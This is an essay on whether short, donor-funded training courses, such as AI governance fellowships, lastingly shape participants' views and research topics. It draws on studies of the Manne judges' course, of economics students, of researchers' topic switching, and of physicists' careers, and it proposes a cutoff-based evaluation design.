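The effect of a short course is easier to estimate if the organisers do not choose who attends. Ash, Chen and Naidu (*Ideas Have Consequences*, 2026) studied such a case, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. From 1976 to 1998, this two-week course taught American judges law and economics, a school of thought that uses economics to analyse legal rules and evaluates them mainly by their efficiency. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

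Corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of the program for judges that Henry Manne founded. He once wrote to 11 major corporations asking for $10,000 each, and all of them paid within weeks. He said, "I related it heavily to antitrust", the law that limits monopolies. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal.

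Manne invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s more judges applied than the course could hold, so late applicants had to wait for another session. This helped Ash and colleagues because it made the year in which a judge attended partly a matter of luck. They compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with the decisions of colleagues who attended in other years. In simplified form, their model is

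decision = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error

where γ is the estimated effect. The first term removes lasting differences between judges, such as party. The second removes changes that affected a whole court. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should have heard much the same cases as their colleagues. Ash and colleagues left judges who never attended out of the main comparison, because those judges had already been ruling differently and changing at a different rate.

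They applied this to about 200,000 appeals decided between 1970 and 2005, and to about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | How long it lasted, or how secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | Clear for three years; no clear effect in the long run |
| Appeal votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving this way |
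| Prison sentences after conviction | Up about 6 percentage points | Clear for two years, then uncertain |
| Conservative votes in appeals unrelated to economics | No clear change | Small sample |

The increase in votes against agencies is large, but other results are more secure. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to shift in the three years before they took the course. This early shift disappears when Ash and colleagues account for either the influence of fellow judges who had taken the course or each judge's own trend, but they acknowledge that some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. The result also depends on weighting each judge's year equally, regardless of how many cases the judge heard.

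In the sentencing results, the increase was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs but only 4 points for drug crimes, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This difference is hard to explain by selection. Friedman, who lectured on the course, wanted to legalise drugs, but judges who were simply becoming harsher would have had little reason to make an exception for drug crimes.

The evidence is weak on antitrust, the subject Manne had used to raise money. In a 2022 working paper, Ash and colleagues reported that judges became more lenient towards companies. In a later manuscript, they base their year-by-year estimates on about 100 antitrust cases and describe most of their antitrust results as noisy or null. Donors may have changed judges' thinking in general without getting the particular change they had been led to expect.

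Ash and colleagues also converted one result into a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their decision among those who would otherwise have decided differently. Their lowest estimate for conservative votes in economics cases is 5 percentage points, and 46% of these votes were conservative beforehand:

0.05 / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

For comparison, they cite an estimate of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting. Their own estimate for the first six years after the course is much higher, at 30 points, but it comes from a small sample.

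This evidence doesn't show how long the effects of the training lasted. Every judge in the main comparison eventually attended, so those who had not yet attended would later get the same training. Ash and colleagues therefore say their design can identify only short-run effects. When they added judges who never attended, the effect on economics language was no longer clear, probably because those judges were learning the same ideas elsewhere. The same could easily happen in AI governance, where someone who missed a course in 2022 has since had many chances to hear about chip controls.

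### How far judges resemble new researchers

Like the training in AI governance, the Manne course was short and free, donors with an interest in the subject paid for it, and it gave people a general way of thinking rather than instructions. Its organisers also kept in touch, sending judges more material and inviting them to later events. Some judges went on to advanced courses, so part of the estimated effect may come from what happened after the two weeks. Any effect on a BlueDot graduate who goes on to a fellowship could likewise come partly from the fellowship.

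Samuelson's name on the list of speakers made the course look balanced, but he usually lectured on personal investment. George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the liberal economists were restricted to topics quite unfamiliar to them, and said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". A reading list that includes several critics may likewise be less balanced than it looks if their texts are optional or about something else.

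But Ash and colleagues studied judges, who, unlike researchers, do not choose the questions they answer. The results show that a course can change experienced professionals' conclusions, which is a reason not to be too reassured when a funder says it welcomes any conclusion. They cannot show whether a course changes which questions people choose to study.

New AI governance researchers also have a stronger career incentive than federal judges to stick with what they learned. They need references, jobs and often grants from people who care about the same questions as the course, whereas the judges had jobs for life and owed Manne nothing. An AI governance programme could therefore have more lasting results than the Manne course even if its readings were less persuasive, because employers would keep rewarding what its alumni had learned.

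### Whether economics makes students selfish

Economists have argued for decades over whether studying economics changes people. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) raises the worry that students who repeatedly meet a model in which people act out of self-interest start to do the same.

Frank and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both betray. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partner, compared with about 39% of other students. Academic economists were also more likely than academics in other subjects to give nothing to charity. Frank and colleagues recognised that such comparisons cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection, since less cooperative people may choose economics.

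They therefore also questioned students at the start and end of a term, for example about whether they would return a lost envelope of cash. Students in a microeconomics class whose teacher specialised in game theory became more cynical than students in an astronomy class. The change was smaller in a microeconomics class whose teacher studied economic development in China. Following the same people over time gives better evidence of an effect, though students may have chosen their teachers and a term is very short.

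Other evidence suggested that economics attracts people who already behave differently. Etzioni (2015), reviewing this research, describes an experiment by Carter and Irons in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Economics students offered their partners less than other students did. Carter and Irons found the same difference among first-year students, who had not yet studied much economics, and concluded that economists are born rather than made.

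Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) made a different objection in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* They accepted that economics students seemed less cooperative in surveys and games, but doubted that this was good evidence of how they behaved in real life. They left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms, as if somebody had lost them. People returned 56% of the envelopes from economics classes and 31% of those from other classes. With about 30 envelopes in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the result is not what one would expect if economics made students dishonest.

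*Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, a 1996 reply by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, conceded that the evidence from surveys and field experiments was ambiguous. They instead defended the effect by arguing that economics training encourages the view that people are selfish, that this view leads people to expect betrayal, and that people who expect betrayal usually betray first. They thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who denied an effect. That is too generous to their side, because each step can be true on average and the overall effect can still be small. A student may hear about self-interest in a lecture and ignore it when choosing whether to return somebody's money.

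Later studies have used better designs. Ifcher and Zarghamee, as reported by Ash and colleagues, found that a brief economics lesson changed people's choices in cooperation games. Cantoni and others studied a new school curriculum that reached different parts of China at different times, and found that it made students more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Teaching can therefore change opinions as well as attract people who already hold them.

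*Does Economics Make You a Bad Person?* (Conversable Economist, 2014), an overview by the managing editor of the journal that published the original exchange, cautions that surveys show what people say, but not necessarily what they feel or how they act. The same caution applies to a course that asks participants on the last day whether their priorities have changed. A participant who has just spent weeks discussing treaties may sincerely name verification as the most important problem, then spend the next five years on something else.

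### What it costs researchers to change subject

A programme's effect could also last without changing anyone's values, because researchers find it hard to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this difficulty with data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Scientists must decide whether the money is worth changing topics for, so their choices show how reluctant they are to change.

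Myers used software to score how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to a proposed project. To get a scientist to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding. One standard deviation is a small change. In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Three possible next projects, each one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in that virus. Most outsiders would see all three as the same specialty.

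The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of Myers's paper, reports that similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the amount of money on offer. Its effect on the scientist's chance of applying was roughly 100 times larger at the top percentile than at the 80th. Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' cost.

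Even scientists who accept money to work on a topic may not stay with it. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new direction* covers 10,475 British grant-holders in physics, engineering and bioscience, and compares people whose funder had set the aims of their grant with similar people who had set their own. Those with funder-set aims changed their interests more, but both groups tended to drift back towards their original subjects. The equivalent in a fellowship would be someone who studies export controls for three months because a supervisor does, and then returns to trade law.

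Changing topics can also reduce the impact of a researcher's work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that research tends to have less impact the further it is from its author's earlier work, across fields and career stages. A researcher who expects this penalty has a good reason to stay in their first specialty, even if they chose it almost by accident.

These findings probably overstate how hard it is to change topics within AI governance. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost over $100,000, while someone who moves from treaties to liability law mostly needs time to read. Governance researchers do build contacts and a reputation in one area, but many write for officials whose priorities change every year.

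### How far interests move over a career

Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, followed 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. The journals label papers with codes for 67 main topics. Jia and colleagues worked out how much of each physicist's first eight papers belonged to each topic, did the same for the last eight, and compared the two:

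J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the lists of topic shares at the start and end. The fraction is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no topic in common, so J runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change.

An invented example from AI governance may make this clearer. A researcher's early papers are half on verifying treaties and half on export controls. The later ones are half on export controls and half on jobs. In the order treaties, export controls, jobs, the lists are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and

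J = 1 − 0.25 / (0.707 × 0.707) = 0.5

Most of the physicists had changed little, and the number of people fell roughly exponentially as J, the measure of change, rose. Complete changes were very rare. At first sight, this suggests that an early choice of subject lasts for decades.

But Jia and colleagues also found that physicists were more likely to write about a subject they had studied recently than one they had studied long ago, and seldom returned to a subject after leaving it. They tended to move to closely related subjects, and a few ended up a long way from where they began. When the researchers put each physicist's papers in random order, large changes in subject became much rarer than in the real careers, so the physicists had not been moving back and forth among a fixed set of interests.

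If AI governance researchers behave similarly, a first project affects later ones mainly by determining which subjects are close enough to move to next. A fellow who starts with chip security might move to export controls and then to industrial policy, and after ten years might rarely think about chips. The canonical question would have influenced this career, but a count of alumni still working on it would not show that.

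The physics data probably make careers look steadier than they are. They leave out anyone who left after a few papers, as well as any work in other publishers' journals. The 67 topics are also broad, so a physicist could make a substantial change within one of them and still score close to zero. A similarly broad topic such as "international AI policy" might include both treaties and export controls. And a physicist who never moves may stay because of a teacher or a lifelong interest, and it is impossible to tell which from the papers alone.

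### Alumni who moved, and alumni who disagreed

BlueDot, ERA and Horizon have published follow-ups on where their alumni work, but not on which questions those alumni study. A graduate at a government institute would be counted the same way whether they were testing models for dangerous abilities or writing about AI and wages.

Some people have moved towards the commonly taught questions and others away from them. Tao Burga moved from nuclear command systems to the governance of chips. Luke Drago, once BlueDot's governance specialist, co-wrote essays on the economy, which has no unit of its own in the course.

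Some alumni also reject ideas that their programme's critics expect them to hold. Several Horizon fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Harvard participant who criticised the readings wanted less material on bias. Alumni can disagree with a syllabus and still work on its questions, for example by writing an essay on why a treaty could never work.

These cases rule out the idea that training fixes everyone's subject for good. They give no estimate of how often it does so.

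### A test that programmes could run

Fellowships already have most of the information needed for a much better estimate. They rank applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff probably had similar careers and interests to those just below it, so a later difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the programme. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

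A programme could carry out the test in four steps:

1. Before making offers, save each applicant's score and record the research questions in the application.
2. After one, three and five years, collect the publications of everyone near the line, including people who were rejected.
3. Have readers who do not know who attended sort the publications by subject.
4. Compare the two groups' share of work on canonical questions, and how far each person has moved from the questions in the application.

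The first step matters because selectors may reject someone for having an unusual subject. If IAPS turns down a good applicant on labour policy because no mentor is available, the rejected applicants will differ in their interests from the accepted ones before the programme begins. A programme with ten places left and 30 applicants it considers equally good could avoid this with a lottery, which would be no less fair than choosing between them on a tiny difference in score.

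Some rejected applicants will join a different fellowship. Suppose everyone above the line attends, 40% of those below it find a similar programme, and the groups' later shares of canonical work differ by 6 points. All of these numbers are invented. If the fellowships have similar effects, the effect of attending one is

6 / (1 − 0.4) = 10 points

Someone who ignored the other fellowships would report only 6.

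Small numbers are a bigger problem. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares working on canonical questions. To tell 60% from 30%, a study needs about 40 people in each group. To tell 40% from 30%, it needs about 350. GovAI has more than 100 full-time fellows a year, but only some of them are close to the line, so several programmes would have to combine several years of data to find a modest effect. They could start at once with past applicants whose publications are public, and look for the large effects first.

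This would test whether a whole fellowship matters, including its pay, contacts and reputation. To test the readings alone, BlueDot could randomly assign some discussion groups a week on liability or labour and others a week on verification, keep everything else the same, and compare what participants write about afterwards. BlueDot teaches far more people than the fellowships do, so it could reach a useful sample much sooner. If the two sets of graduates were still writing about different subjects three years later, it would be hard to explain that by differences in who had applied.
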